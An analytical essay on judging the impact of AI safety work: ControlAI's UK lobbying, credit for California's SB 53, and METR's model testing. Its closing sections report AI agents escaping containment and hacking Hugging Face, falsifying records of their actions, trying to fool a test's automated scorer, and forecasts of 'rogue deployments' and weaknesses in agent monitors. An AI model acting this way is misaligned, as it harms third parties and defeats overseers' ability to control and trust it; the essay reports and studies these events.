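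The amendment, NC12, was the closest the campaign had come to legislation by May. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, drafted it with the group's input and tabled it in March 2026 as an addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The text, which ControlAI published as *Alex Sobel's amendment*, would have let regulations give a minister the power to shut down data centers, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency. Data center operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular exercises. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, 11 MPs supported the plan and the government had not endorsed it.

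The House of Commons debated the bill on 16 June. Hansard (2026), the official record, shows that Sobel chose not to push NC12 to a vote and asked the minister to consider adding it to the bill. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the bill already let the government give orders to regulated companies when a threat to their systems endangers national security. Such an order could require a company to stop using an AI model and isolate it.

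If Narayan is right, passing NC12 into law would have added less than its supporters hoped. The law might still have mattered, because isolating a model at one company is a narrower step than shutting down a data center.

A vote on NC12 would probably have failed. MPs voted on three other amendments that day and rejected each by at least 84 votes, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The bill then passed the Commons without NC12.

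In the fall the government began to act on its own. On 12 October, Narayan (2026) said in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that the government would consider how the same bill could better protect essential services from emerging threats. A week later it tabled an amendment on AI security incidents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to find out how such incidents occur and stop them from happening again. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a clause tabled at about the same time would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

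ControlAI might reasonably hope that it contributed to this, but Narayan cited AI-enabled cyberattacks and increasingly autonomous AI agents, both of which would have worried the government without any campaign. The new amendment also differs from NC12 because it concerns investigating incidents rather than shutting systems down. To find out whether the campaign mattered, someone would have to ask officials when they started drafting and what prompted them, which is the kind of evidence used in process tracing.

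Sobel had introduced his own bill on 8 September to ban the development and use of superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter supporting it. The government said the bill was not the right approach. The letter asks for more than the original statement does, so signing it is better evidence of commitment. The government's response is evidence that a campaign can have plenty of support in Parliament without persuading the people who control what Parliament passes.

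### Eight other campaigns

In 2026, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns to judge whether 125 signatures in 16 months was a lot. They chose well-known, fairly successful campaigns that varied in method, size and political setting. They collected figures on how many people each had signed up, how long it took and how many staff it had. They also recorded the advantages each campaign started with, such as founders who already knew politicians, celebrity backers or a sympathetic public.

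Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI supplied some of the data and had the chance to comment on a draft. The authors disclose all of this and invite criticism.

They calculate that ControlAI signed up about 94 lawmakers a year, or 31 per staff member working on parliamentary advocacy. They conclude that it was among the fastest and most efficient campaigns in the set, and that it started with the fewest advantages.

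The table below recalculates these rates from the authors' figures. It leaves out two campaigns that didn't aim to sign up members of Parliament. Greenpeace's Climate Vote collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in about two months.

| Campaign | Lawmakers | Period | Per year | Advocacy staff | Per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
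| ControlAI, all signatories | 125 | 16 months | 94 | about 3 | 31 |
| ControlAI, Westminster only | 93 | 16 months | 70 | about 3 | 23 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 1 year | 87 | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 | 6–12 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | about 50 | 3 years | 17 | 0.5–2 | 8–33 |
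| Conservative Environment Network, at its peak | 130 | 15 years | 9 | 3–5 | 2–3 |
| Results UK (international development) | 375 | 40 years | 9 | 6–8 | 1–2 |

ControlAI seems to have gained supporters quickly. But whether it was more efficient than Zero Hour, the campaign judged closest to it in structure, depends entirely on how many advocacy staff Zero Hour had. If Zero Hour had two, it gained 22 supporters per staff member each year, fewer than ControlAI, but if it had only one, it gained 45, far more than ControlAI. The two campaigns would be equal if Zero Hour had about 1.4 advocacy staff, and nobody can estimate a mostly voluntary organization's staffing that precisely.

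Zero Hour's 246 parliamentary supporters all sit at Westminster. Limiting ControlAI's count to Westminster too lowers it to 70 a year, behind the People's Pledge, and 23 per staff member, near the bottom of Zero Hour's range. This is slightly unfair to ControlAI, because its staff also spent time on the devolved legislatures. But counting only paid staff makes campaigns that rely on volunteers look more efficient than they are, and some of Zero Hour's more than 75,000 registered supporters presumably did unpaid work.

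The difference in time periods is a bigger problem. A new campaign signs up the most willing lawmakers first, so it should gain supporters faster in its first 16 months than another campaign does on average over five or 40 years. ControlAI's figures suggest this kind of slowdown. It had more than 110 UK supporters by the end of January 2026, or roughly eight a month, then gained fewer than 15 in the next three months, or fewer than five a month. It was also expanding abroad at the time, so running out of willing lawmakers may not be the only reason. A fairer comparison would use the first 16 months of every campaign.

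The campaigns also counted quite different commitments. The Big Ask counted signatures on an early day motion, a kind of parliamentary petition that MPs can sign with very little effort or political risk. Results UK counted members of parliamentary interest groups. The authors rate ControlAI's request as highly demanding because extinction from AI was so unfamiliar to lawmakers. This is partly fair, but the statement begins with what Nobel Prize winners and AI companies' own chief executives have said about extinction, and ends by asking the UK to keep an existing promise to regulate. Supporting that is much safer for a Labour MP than opposing the government. It also suggests that ControlAI started with some advantages that the authors didn't count.

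### Does signing lead to anything?

A funder with no other evidence on whether a new campaign will work can use comparable campaigns to estimate a base rate, meaning how often campaigns of that kind succeed. But a base rate has to include the failures. This comparison includes only fairly successful campaigns, so a funder can't use it to estimate how often a campaign with 100 or so supporters goes on to change the law. The same selection makes ControlAI's speed more impressive than it would be against a random set of campaigns.

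Even within this set, the number of signatures is a poor predictor of legislation. The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, and the People's Pledge, with only 87 MPs, contributed to the referendum on leaving the EU. Zero Hour had almost three times as many supporters as the People's Pledge but was still campaigning for its bill. Support can also fall quickly. The Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 MPs before the 2024 election and 49 after it.

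A better study would start with a list of campaigns compiled by somebody else, such as all the early day motions from a given parliament that asked for a new law. For each one, the researchers would record how many members signed in the first 16 months and whether the law passed within, say, five years. If 5% of campaigns with ControlAI's level of support succeeded, against 3% of those with hardly any, a funder would know not to pay much for signatures. Even a large gap wouldn't prove that signatures cause laws to pass, because a popular idea is more likely both to gain signatures and to become law.

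The authors acknowledge most of this. They say that signatures are not policy, and that some lawmakers might have come to similar views without ControlAI. They still think ControlAI was clearly the major contributor, because they found no other country where lawmakers have acknowledged extinction risk so publicly. That seems reasonable evidence that ControlAI got British lawmakers to speak out, though Britain also hosted the first international AI safety summit and may have been unusually receptive.

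Their final conclusion is that funding ControlAI is among the most cost-effective options for anyone worried about extinction from superintelligence, which goes much further than the evidence. The comparison counts staff instead of spending, includes no other AI safety organization and doesn't estimate any effect on risk. Even the fastest signature campaign in British history would be a bad use of money if the signatures changed nothing.

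### What research on lobbying has found

Wider evidence suggests that lobbying sometimes works, but that its effects are hard to predict. Burstein and Linton (2002) reviewed 53 articles on political organizations and policy change, containing 230 estimated effects. About half were statistically significant, and only about a fifth were large enough to matter in practice. The true share may be lower because journals tend to publish positive results, or higher because researchers mostly study famous controversies, where public opinion limits lobbyists' influence the most.

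*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) followed a random sample of issues in Washington for four years. It found that defenders of the status quo usually got what they wanted, and that allies high up in government mattered more than money, which had little relation to who won unless one side had far more of it.

These findings are mostly discouraging for ControlAI, which wants a major change and has concentrated on backbench MPs and peers. According to lgonza and the co-author, it had about one documented meeting with a minister while AI companies and their allies had at least 530. British governments also control most of what Parliament passes, so ministers may matter even more in London than senior officials do in Washington. However, lawmakers may be easier to influence on an issue that few of them have heard of than on an old one, because they haven't yet taken a position.

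Most of this research compares groups that chose when and whom to lobby, so it can't easily separate the effect of lobbying from the effect of picking winnable fights. Randomized experiments can separate the two. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with an advocacy group that was requesting meetings with 191 congressional offices. All the prospective attendees had donated to political campaigns, but the group told only a random selection of offices this. Senior officials in those offices made themselves available three to four times as often. The experiment measured access, not votes, so it doesn't show that the meetings changed policy, but it shows that an advocacy group can randomize its approaches to a national legislature.

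Other trials have measured votes, and their results conflict. *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (Bergan, 2009) found that emails from the public made New Hampshire legislators substantially more likely to support a smoke-free workplace bill. *Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) estimated that constituents' phone calls to randomly selected Michigan legislators raised support for an anti-bullying bill by about 12 percentage points. But *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer) found no effect of lobbying in four experiments across two state legislatures.

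In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) tested the effect of information instead of pressure. They polled New Mexico voters on a spending proposal and gave the local results to a random half of the state's representatives. Those who received the results were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. This is closer to what ControlAI does in a briefing, although ControlAI's information is mostly about the danger of a technology, not what voters want.

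All four studies took place in American states, where legislators are freer to ignore their party than British MPs are. ControlAI has had more modest results with letters. Its British subscribers have sent lawmakers more than 10,000 emails, and lgonza and the co-author estimate that these produced 5 to 10 signatories, or at least 1,000 emails per signature. The emails may still be worthwhile, because they cost ControlAI very little and may make lawmakers more willing to accept a meeting.

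### Randomizing who gets briefed first

ControlAI could run its own experiment without refusing anyone a briefing. It averaged about ten UK meetings a month, and the House of Commons alone has 650 members, so most lawmakers have to wait anyway. It could randomize part of the briefing order and compare lawmakers briefed early with those still waiting.

In a randomized test, ControlAI would pair lawmakers who had agreed to a meeting, matching them by party, chamber and any earlier interest in AI. One lawmaker in each pair, picked at random, would get a briefing immediately and the other three months later. Just before the second briefing, someone who didn't know which lawmaker had been briefed would search the public record for speeches, written questions, amendments and letters about superintelligence. A news event during those three months, such as the release of an alarming new model, would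 affect both groups equally, which is a large advantage over comparing ControlAI with a campaign from 2005.

Signatures on ControlAI's statement would be a poor measure of the briefing's effect, because ControlAI asks for them during the briefing, and lawmakers still waiting for a briefing will almost never have signed. The briefing would look powerful even if a short email could have done as much. ControlAI could instead send both groups the same new request, such as the September letter, and compare how many sign.

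Suppose that 5% of the waiting lawmakers would take some public step on superintelligence within three months, and that a briefing raises this to 15%. Using the same formula as for fellowship programs, the number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.15 − 0.05)² ≈ 137

ControlAI would need more than a year to brief 137 people at its British pace, but it has worked faster elsewhere. Miotti reports that one staff member in Canada and one in Germany together briefed about 50 lawmakers in two months. By March 2026 ControlAI had briefed more than 90 congressional offices in the United States, which leaves over 400 that it could include in a trial.

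Holding the lottery after lawmakers accept allows a smaller trial. If ControlAI randomized its invitations instead, and only half of the invited lawmakers came, the expected difference between the groups would fall from 10 points to 5, and the trial would need about 430 lawmakers in each group.

The waiting group won't be completely unaffected, because lawmakers talk to one another. If a briefed MP persuades a friend who hasn't been briefed, the trial will underestimate the effect. ControlAI could reduce this problem by pairing people who rarely work together, but it can't remove it in a parliament where everyone votes in the same building.

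As with fellowships, an average effect can miss the few people who matter most. Sobel alone tabled both NC12 and the bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI would also be foolish to make a minister or committee chair wait three months for a study. It could brief such people immediately, leave them out of the trial and examine their cases one by one.

Sempere's objection that most policy projects offer too few cases for a trial is right when the outcome is a law. A trial would need nearly 200 bills in each group to detect that lobbying raises a bill's chance of passing from 10% to 20%, and ControlAI has contributed to two. The objection is much weaker when the outcome is what individual lawmakers do, since one parliament has hundreds of them and ControlAI already works in four countries. ControlAI could therefore use a trial to learn whether its briefings change how lawmakers behave. But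 if one of its bills passes, a trial could not show how much credit ControlAI deserves, especially if several other groups lobbied for the same bill.

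## California's SB 53: dividing credit for a law among several groups

California enacted Senate Bill 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, in September 2025. Three advocacy groups, a state senator, a panel of experts and an AI company had supported or influenced it. To estimate what each contributed, an evaluator has to reconstruct how the law came about.

### From veto to signature

State Senator Scott Wiener's first attempt was SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on empirical evidence. He asked three experts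 to lead a working group on the subject.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, at first covered only whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The state Senate passed it 37–0 on 28 May 2025. The working group published its final report on 17 June, recommending that the state trust companies to manage risks but verify what they say. Three weeks later, Wiener amended the bill to require the largest companies to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents (Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

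The bill had three sponsors: Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that backs a bill and usually helps draft it. Anthropic supported the bill, while several trade groups opposed it or demanded changes. In early September, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Assembly then passed the bill 45–7, according to the California Legislature (2025), and Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September. Some of the industry's largest companies had spent millions on a last attempt to stop it, according to GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*.

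### What the groups say they did

Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) calls the signing the end of a "multi-year campaign" led by Wiener and the three sponsors. In its July statement on the amendments, Encode AI (2025) described itself as a co-sponsor and said the bill built on the working group's ideas. In the same statement, Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project also pointed to the group's report and claimed no role beyond co-sponsorship.

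Encode more boldly claimed to have been "instrumental" in rallying opposition to a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, which could have blocked SB 53. It had organized five open letters representing more than 150 organizations. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. That margin is weak evidence that no single group was decisive, because senators often join the winning side once they know the result.

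By contrast, the Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) credits the working group's report and quotes its three leaders, but mentions none of the sponsors. These accounts are all compatible, because none estimates what would have happened without a particular group.

### Testing the explanations

Process tracing is a way to test causal claims about a single event. The evaluator lists rival explanations, works out what evidence each one predicts, and looks for evidence that separates them. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, describes four tests, which differ in how much an explanation gains by passing and loses by failing:

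- A straw-in-the-wind test barely changes the picture. A sponsor's press release claiming credit is an example, since the sponsor would probably have issued it either way.
- An explanation must pass a hoop test to survive, but passing doesn't confirm it. If the sponsors shaped the transparency rules, they must have been working on the bill before the rules appeared.
- Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, while failing weakens it only somewhat. A dated draft from Encode containing clauses that later appeared in the bill would pass.
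- A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, notes that evaluators rarely find such evidence.

In a 2019 addendum, Collier recommends newer versions of the method that use Bayes' rule to treat these tests as matters of degree. Suppose an evaluator starts out 50% confident that the sponsors originated the transparency rules, and expects a 40% chance of finding a matching early draft if they did and a 5% chance if they didn't. Finding one raises the evaluator's confidence to 89%, and searching without success lowers it to 39%. If the chance of a press release claiming credit is 95% in the first case and 90% in the second, finding one raises confidence from 50% to only 51%.

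Four explanations for SB 53 seem worth testing.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The sponsors shaped the bill | They were involved before the transparency rules appeared, and their drafts match the text | All three sponsored the earlier version, but it is unclear who wrote which clause |
| The expert report made the difference | The bill changed after the report and followed its advice | Wiener added transparency and incident reporting three weeks later, but legislators removed the audits |
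| Company support made the difference | A company backed the bill before Newsom signed it, and the rules resemble existing practice | Both are true of Anthropic, but major trade groups did not support the bill |
| Wiener would have succeeded anyway | He had tried before and reused his earlier ideas | Both are true, but he had the sponsors' help throughout |

The three sponsors pass the hoop test because the Senate Judiciary Committee listed them as sponsors when the bill still covered only whistleblowers and CalCompute. But that version didn't include the transparency rules, so the sponsors may have had little to do with adding those rules.

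Newsom's signature most needs explaining, because the legislature passed both of Wiener's bills, but Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. Wiener's persistence explains why there was a second bill, but not why the result was different, since he wrote both. The main differences the second time were that the report existed and the bill was much narrower.

This makes the report a strong candidate for credit, though perhaps not as a source of ideas. SB 1047 would already have made companies' safety records public in redacted form. Wiener also had an obvious reason to cite the governor's own experts, even if something else had inspired the amendments. The report may have mattered mainly because it made it easier for Newsom to accept another bill from Wiener after vetoing SB 1047.

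The public evidence is strongest for what opponents removed from the bill, and weaker for what its sponsors added. The Assembly committee lists a dozen ways legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". This evidence is close to conclusive because it is an official explanation written at the time. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also reports that industry lobbying weakened the law.

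These explanations are compatible. BetterEvaluation's *Process tracing draft protocol* tells evaluators to rule out explanations that conflict with the evidence and then estimate how much each remaining one contributed. The public evidence supports a combined explanation in which Wiener provided the bill, the report and the amendments made it acceptable to Newsom, and the sponsors helped to an unknown extent.

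Contribution analysis is a related method that follows an organization's whole theory of change. The evaluator checks the evidence for each link, considers other explanations, and looks for more evidence where the case is weakest. For a sponsor of SB 53, the links run from its advice to the bill's text, the governor's signature, companies' behavior, and lower risk. There is good evidence that the sponsors worked on the bill, but the evidence gets weaker at each later link. The method can support a claim that a sponsor contributed, but it doesn't normally show how much.

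### When the credit adds up to 300%

If the law needed all three sponsors, each can truthfully claim 100% of the result, as could Victoria and the two organizations behind her $1 million donation. A donor who adds up the sponsors' reports will then double count, finding three laws instead of one.

The Shapley value avoids it. Imagine the parties joining one at a time, in every possible order, and credit each party with whatever its arrival adds. A party's share is its average over all the orders:

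share of party i = (1 ÷ n!) × Σ [v(i and everyone before i) − v(everyone before i)]

Here n is the number of parties, the sum covers all n! orders, and v is 1 if a set of parties could have got the law passed and 0 if it couldn't. If there are three parties and all are necessary, the law becomes possible only when the last one joins. Each party is last in two of the six orders, so each gets one third of the credit.

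The shares become unequal when some parties can replace each other. Suppose the law needs a senator (A) and either of two groups (B or C), each of which could do the drafting and lobbying alone.

| Order of arrival | Who makes the law possible |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A gets the credit in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3, while B and C get 1/6 each. The simple counterfactual gives A 100% and gives B and C nothing, because either one could have left without changing the result. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) finds the same split for an employer and two equally good applicants for one job.

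### Which number to use

B's managers should use the simple counterfactual to decide whether to work on the bill. If C will certainly do the work, B would add nothing and should spend its money elsewhere, even though joining would earn it a one-sixth share of the credit. If C is only 70% likely to do the work, B raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points, assuming A does its part.

The bill can still fail if B and C each assume that the other will act, because then neither does. They need to decide together, or at least tell each other their plans. A funder that supports both should compare funding both, one or neither. It would find that the first group it funds secures the whole law and the second adds nothing.

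The Shapley value is better for dividing credit afterward, such as when a donor splits a prize or adds up several grantees' results. Sempere also argues that organizations would make better decisions if they maximized it. In the example of Alice and Bob, who can fund a joint project worth 15 units or separate ones worth 10 each, the Shapley value gives each of them 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one. Both therefore choose the separate projects, which are worth 20 units in total.

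That argument fails if Bob has already paid for his half of the joint project. Alice can now add 15 units by completing it or 10 by funding her own project, but she would still make the worse choice if she counted only her 7.5-unit share of the joint project. Defenders of the Shapley value reply that she should treat Bob's payment as fixed and recalculate the shares. This gives the right answer, but only because her share is then the same as her simple counterfactual contribution.

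Replaceable donors cause a similar problem. Suppose a funder can pay for a campaign worth three units that another funder is 99.9% certain to cover otherwise, or for one worth one unit that nobody else will support. A naive Shapley calculation gives the funder 1.5 units for the first campaign and one for the second, but the funder would add only 0.003 units by funding the first and one unit by funding the second.

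The shares also depend on who counts as a separate party. Suppose SB 53 needed Newsom, Wiener, the working group, Anthropic and each of the three sponsors. Each of the seven gets 1/7 of the credit, or 14%. If the evaluator treats the sponsors as one coalition, the coalition gets 1/5 and each sponsor gets about 7%, half its earlier share, even though nothing about the law has changed.

Finally, the calculation needs the result that each combination of parties would have produced. Seven parties have 128 combinations, and only one of them actually happened. Sempere later came to think the calculation was impossible for work on existential risk, but Shapley values are still useful for checking claims of credit that add up to 300%.

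### What the law has changed

The value of a share of the credit depends on the value of the law, and much of SB 53 requires things that leading companies already did. In its endorsement, Anthropic said it already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models, and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches. Wiener and the sponsors also said the rules turned voluntary commitments into law.

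The law mainly affects these documents by stopping companies from abandoning them, which Anthropic said they might otherwise be tempted to do to compete. If a company had an 80% chance of continuing to publish voluntarily, the law accounts for at most 20% of the value of its publications. Companies can also still set their own standards, because the law only requires them to explain how they manage catastrophic risks and to follow the framework they publish. The strictest rules apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, for which a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of revenue.

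Some requirements were probably new for most companies. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and the largest must regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects some whistleblowers, but late amendments excluded contractors and limited protection to employees whose jobs involve managing safety risks (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*).

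In 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. One of the September amendments had limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, so an earlier version of the bill might have covered the hack. Wiener said Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

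It is too early to judge compliance more broadly, because the law keeps incident reports confidential and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first summary of them until January 2027. Moses (2026) argues in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that companies' own risk reports consistently understate threats and omit important information, including cases of AI agents going rogue. If so, publishing more of these reports will reduce risk less than the sponsors hoped.

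Federal action has not removed the law. Moses still listed it as current in November 2026, although a US Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws. The threat of a lawsuit might make state officials enforce the law more cautiously, but the state has been moving toward stricter rules. In September, Newsom told agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory independent verification and broader incident reporting. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports on a new bill meant to slow AI development.

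SB 53 may also have had effects outside California. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi 2026), credits it with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The report is not fully independent, because one of Ziosi's 12 co-authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also co-led Newsom's working group. New York was already considering its own bill when Newsom signed SB 53, and might well have passed a law anyway. A sponsor that wants credit for the other states' laws would need to trace how each one came about.

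### What a sponsor could claim

A sponsor of SB 53 can defensibly say that it backed the bill from its early version until the signing, alongside two other groups, and that it probably helped. The public evidence doesn't support claiming that the bill would have failed without that sponsor, or that the law has already made a catastrophe less likely.

A more useful claim would include an estimate. For example, a sponsor might say that without its work, there was a 20% chance that Newsom would not have signed a similar law in 2025 and that the law would have come a year later. Its contribution would then be 0.2 × 1 year, or about ten weeks of the law being in force. The other two sponsors could make the same estimate without contradicting it, but a donor still shouldn't add the three together.

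To support such an estimate, the sponsor could give an outside evaluator its dated drafts and a list of the changes it asked for, including those Wiener rejected. The evaluator could then interview Wiener's staff and Newsom's advisers about what decided the outcome. Doing this confidentially would help protect the sponsor's relationships.

A group that studies only its victories will overestimate its influence. Oxfam Great Britain has dealt with this by randomly selecting about eight of its campaigns each year for an external evaluator to study using process tracing, according to BetterEvaluation's *Week 9*. Advocacy groups with only a few bills could examine all of them. Anyone who counts SB 53 as the result of a multi-year campaign should also count the money and time spent on SB 1047.

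## METR and the UK AI Security Institute: tracing tests to decisions

Organizations that test AI models produce information, which reduces risk only if it leads someone to act differently. A developer might delay a release or strengthen a safeguard after a worrying result. A government might change a rule, or the public might learn something that makes a rule change more likely. To estimate an evaluator's contribution, someone has to find those decisions and judge what they would have been without the test.

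METR is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. It says it publishes evidence about AI's abilities, risks and safeguards "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes". In its *Progress Report* for fall 2025, METR promises more specifically that the work will inform companies' risk management and governments' tracking of risk.

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's science department. Its original mission in 2023 was to minimize surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. A year later, in *Our First Year*, its leaders Ilott and Leung described the mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe advanced AI is. An evaluator could achieve either aim without reducing risk, because a government could see a danger coming and still do nothing about it.

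### What a test is worth

The value of information is how much better people's decisions turn out with it than without it. If a developer would release a model no matter what a test found, the test has no value for that decision.

The table gives an example of the chain from a test to a safer release. All the probabilities are invented, and each assumes that the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | Probability | Can an evaluator measure it? |
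|---|---|---|
| The model is dangerous | 2% | Hardly, because there are few clear cases |
| The test shows the danger | 60% | Partly, by testing models that others know to be dangerous |
| The developer acts on the result | 50% | Yes, by comparing the developer's earlier plans with what it did |
| Nobody else would have found the danger in time | 30% | Partly, by comparing dated findings from separate teams |

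Multiplying them gives

0.02 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.0018

The test makes the difference in 0.18% of releases, or about one in 560. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023. If each covered one release with these odds, the chance that any of them made the difference would be less than 3%. The absence of such a case from METR's record is therefore very weak evidence against testing.

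The developer's response is the easiest part to measure, because it leaves records such as release dates and changes to safeguards. Evaluators can also estimate how often they find something new. If an evaluator reports ten problems and the developer's staff had already written down seven, 30% are new, though the staff might later have found some of those on their own.

False alarms count against a test. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of harmless models and the developer delays half of those releases. The test would then needlessly delay 2.45% of all releases, or about 14 for each dangerous release that only this test would have caught. The trade is worthwhile if a dangerous release does more than 14 times as much harm as a needless delay, which is easy to believe if the harm is catastrophic.

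With the same numbers, passing the test lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 2% to about 0.9%. That is useful, but a developer that took a pass as proof of safety and dropped its other checks could take more risk than if it had never run the test.

### GPT-5 and gpt-oss

METR spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports METR's tentative conclusion that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, sabotage AI development, strategically mislead researchers about its abilities, or copy itself and operate outside human control. METR thought the same would probably be true of a slightly better model.

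METR's assessment of GPT-5 didn't clearly change any decision about the release. OpenAI released the model, as it presumably would have done anyway. OpenAI also added safeguards against biological misuse, but METR can't claim credit for those because it had assessed only the risks from the model acting autonomously. METR pointed out that if it had found a serious danger, the best time to deal with it would already have passed. The dangers it was looking for can arise without a public release, when a company uses a model internally or when someone steals it.

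METR affected what OpenAI disclosed. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a new "assurance checklist", which METR used that summer to ask OpenAI for facts that could undermine the test results. OpenAI said, for example, that it had not directly trained GPT-5 to hide misaligned reasoning. It then published a summary of several answers, and it probably wouldn't have published those particular assurances if METR hadn't asked.

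The best-documented case is smaller. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI ran experiments to see whether someone could retrain it to be dangerous in biology, chemistry or hacking. METR (2025) reviewed the methods and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine, though METR's table adds up to eight. METR considered five of the urgent ones implemented and the sixth partly addressed. OpenAI's model card lists the recommendations the company did and did not implement, a practice other developers could easily copy.

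Eight or nine out of 17 shouldn't be used in place of the invented 50% above, even though the two are close. OpenAI accepted only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days, and improving an experiment is much easier than delaying a release. Other outside reviewers also made recommendations, so OpenAI might have made some of the same changes without METR. And better experiments reduce risk only if a bad result could have changed the release.

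Outsiders can't tell whether it could have. METR had asked OpenAI for clear criteria for deciding that a model has dangerous capabilities. OpenAI first answered that it makes a holistic judgment. It later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them.

METR did this work under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says its conclusions stayed the same, but OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the final version. Such differences are useful evidence for process tracing because they can show what changed after METR gave its advice.

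### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, partly solves the timing problem by assessing whole companies periodically, including the models they use internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and some nonpublic information. METR concluded that AI agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could hide a large one from an active investigation or sustain it against a serious effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

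METR's progress report describes these findings at length but names no decision that any of the four companies changed. The most likely place to find one is in their monitoring. METR's *Updates* says that a staff member spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, reported in October, also found some. Both companies have an obvious reason to fix them. If they disclosed how many they fixed, and how many their own staff already knew about, METR could claim a specific contribution. The companies could disclose these numbers without describing any of the vulnerabilities.

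In July, two months after METR's warning, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. This makes the warning look reasonable but not effective, because OpenAI had taken part in the assessment and the attack still happened. The attack might have been worse without METR's work, but there is no public evidence either way.

### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

METR's clearest effect on public knowledge came after that attack. OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spend six days examining what had happened, and the three researchers published a 91-page report in August. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, had earlier checked 80,000 Hours' claims about its own impact.

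Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that the investigation found more agents had taken part than the public knew, and that some had falsified records of their actions. The investigation also found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for ways to fool a test's automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would check how they had reached their answers. Observers had thought the agents wanted the test answers, but the agents already knew how to get those.

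The counterfactual is unusually easy to see here because OpenAI had already published its own account. The differences between the two accounts are a reasonable first estimate of what the investigators added. OpenAI might have disclosed some of that information later under pressure from Congress, in which case the investigation revealed it sooner.

OpenAI also announced changes to its research infrastructure, testing and monitoring. These changes are weaker evidence of METR's influence, because the attack and OpenAI's own investigation are enough to explain them. To credit METR, an evaluator would need to find a specific change that OpenAI made because of something the outside researchers had noticed.

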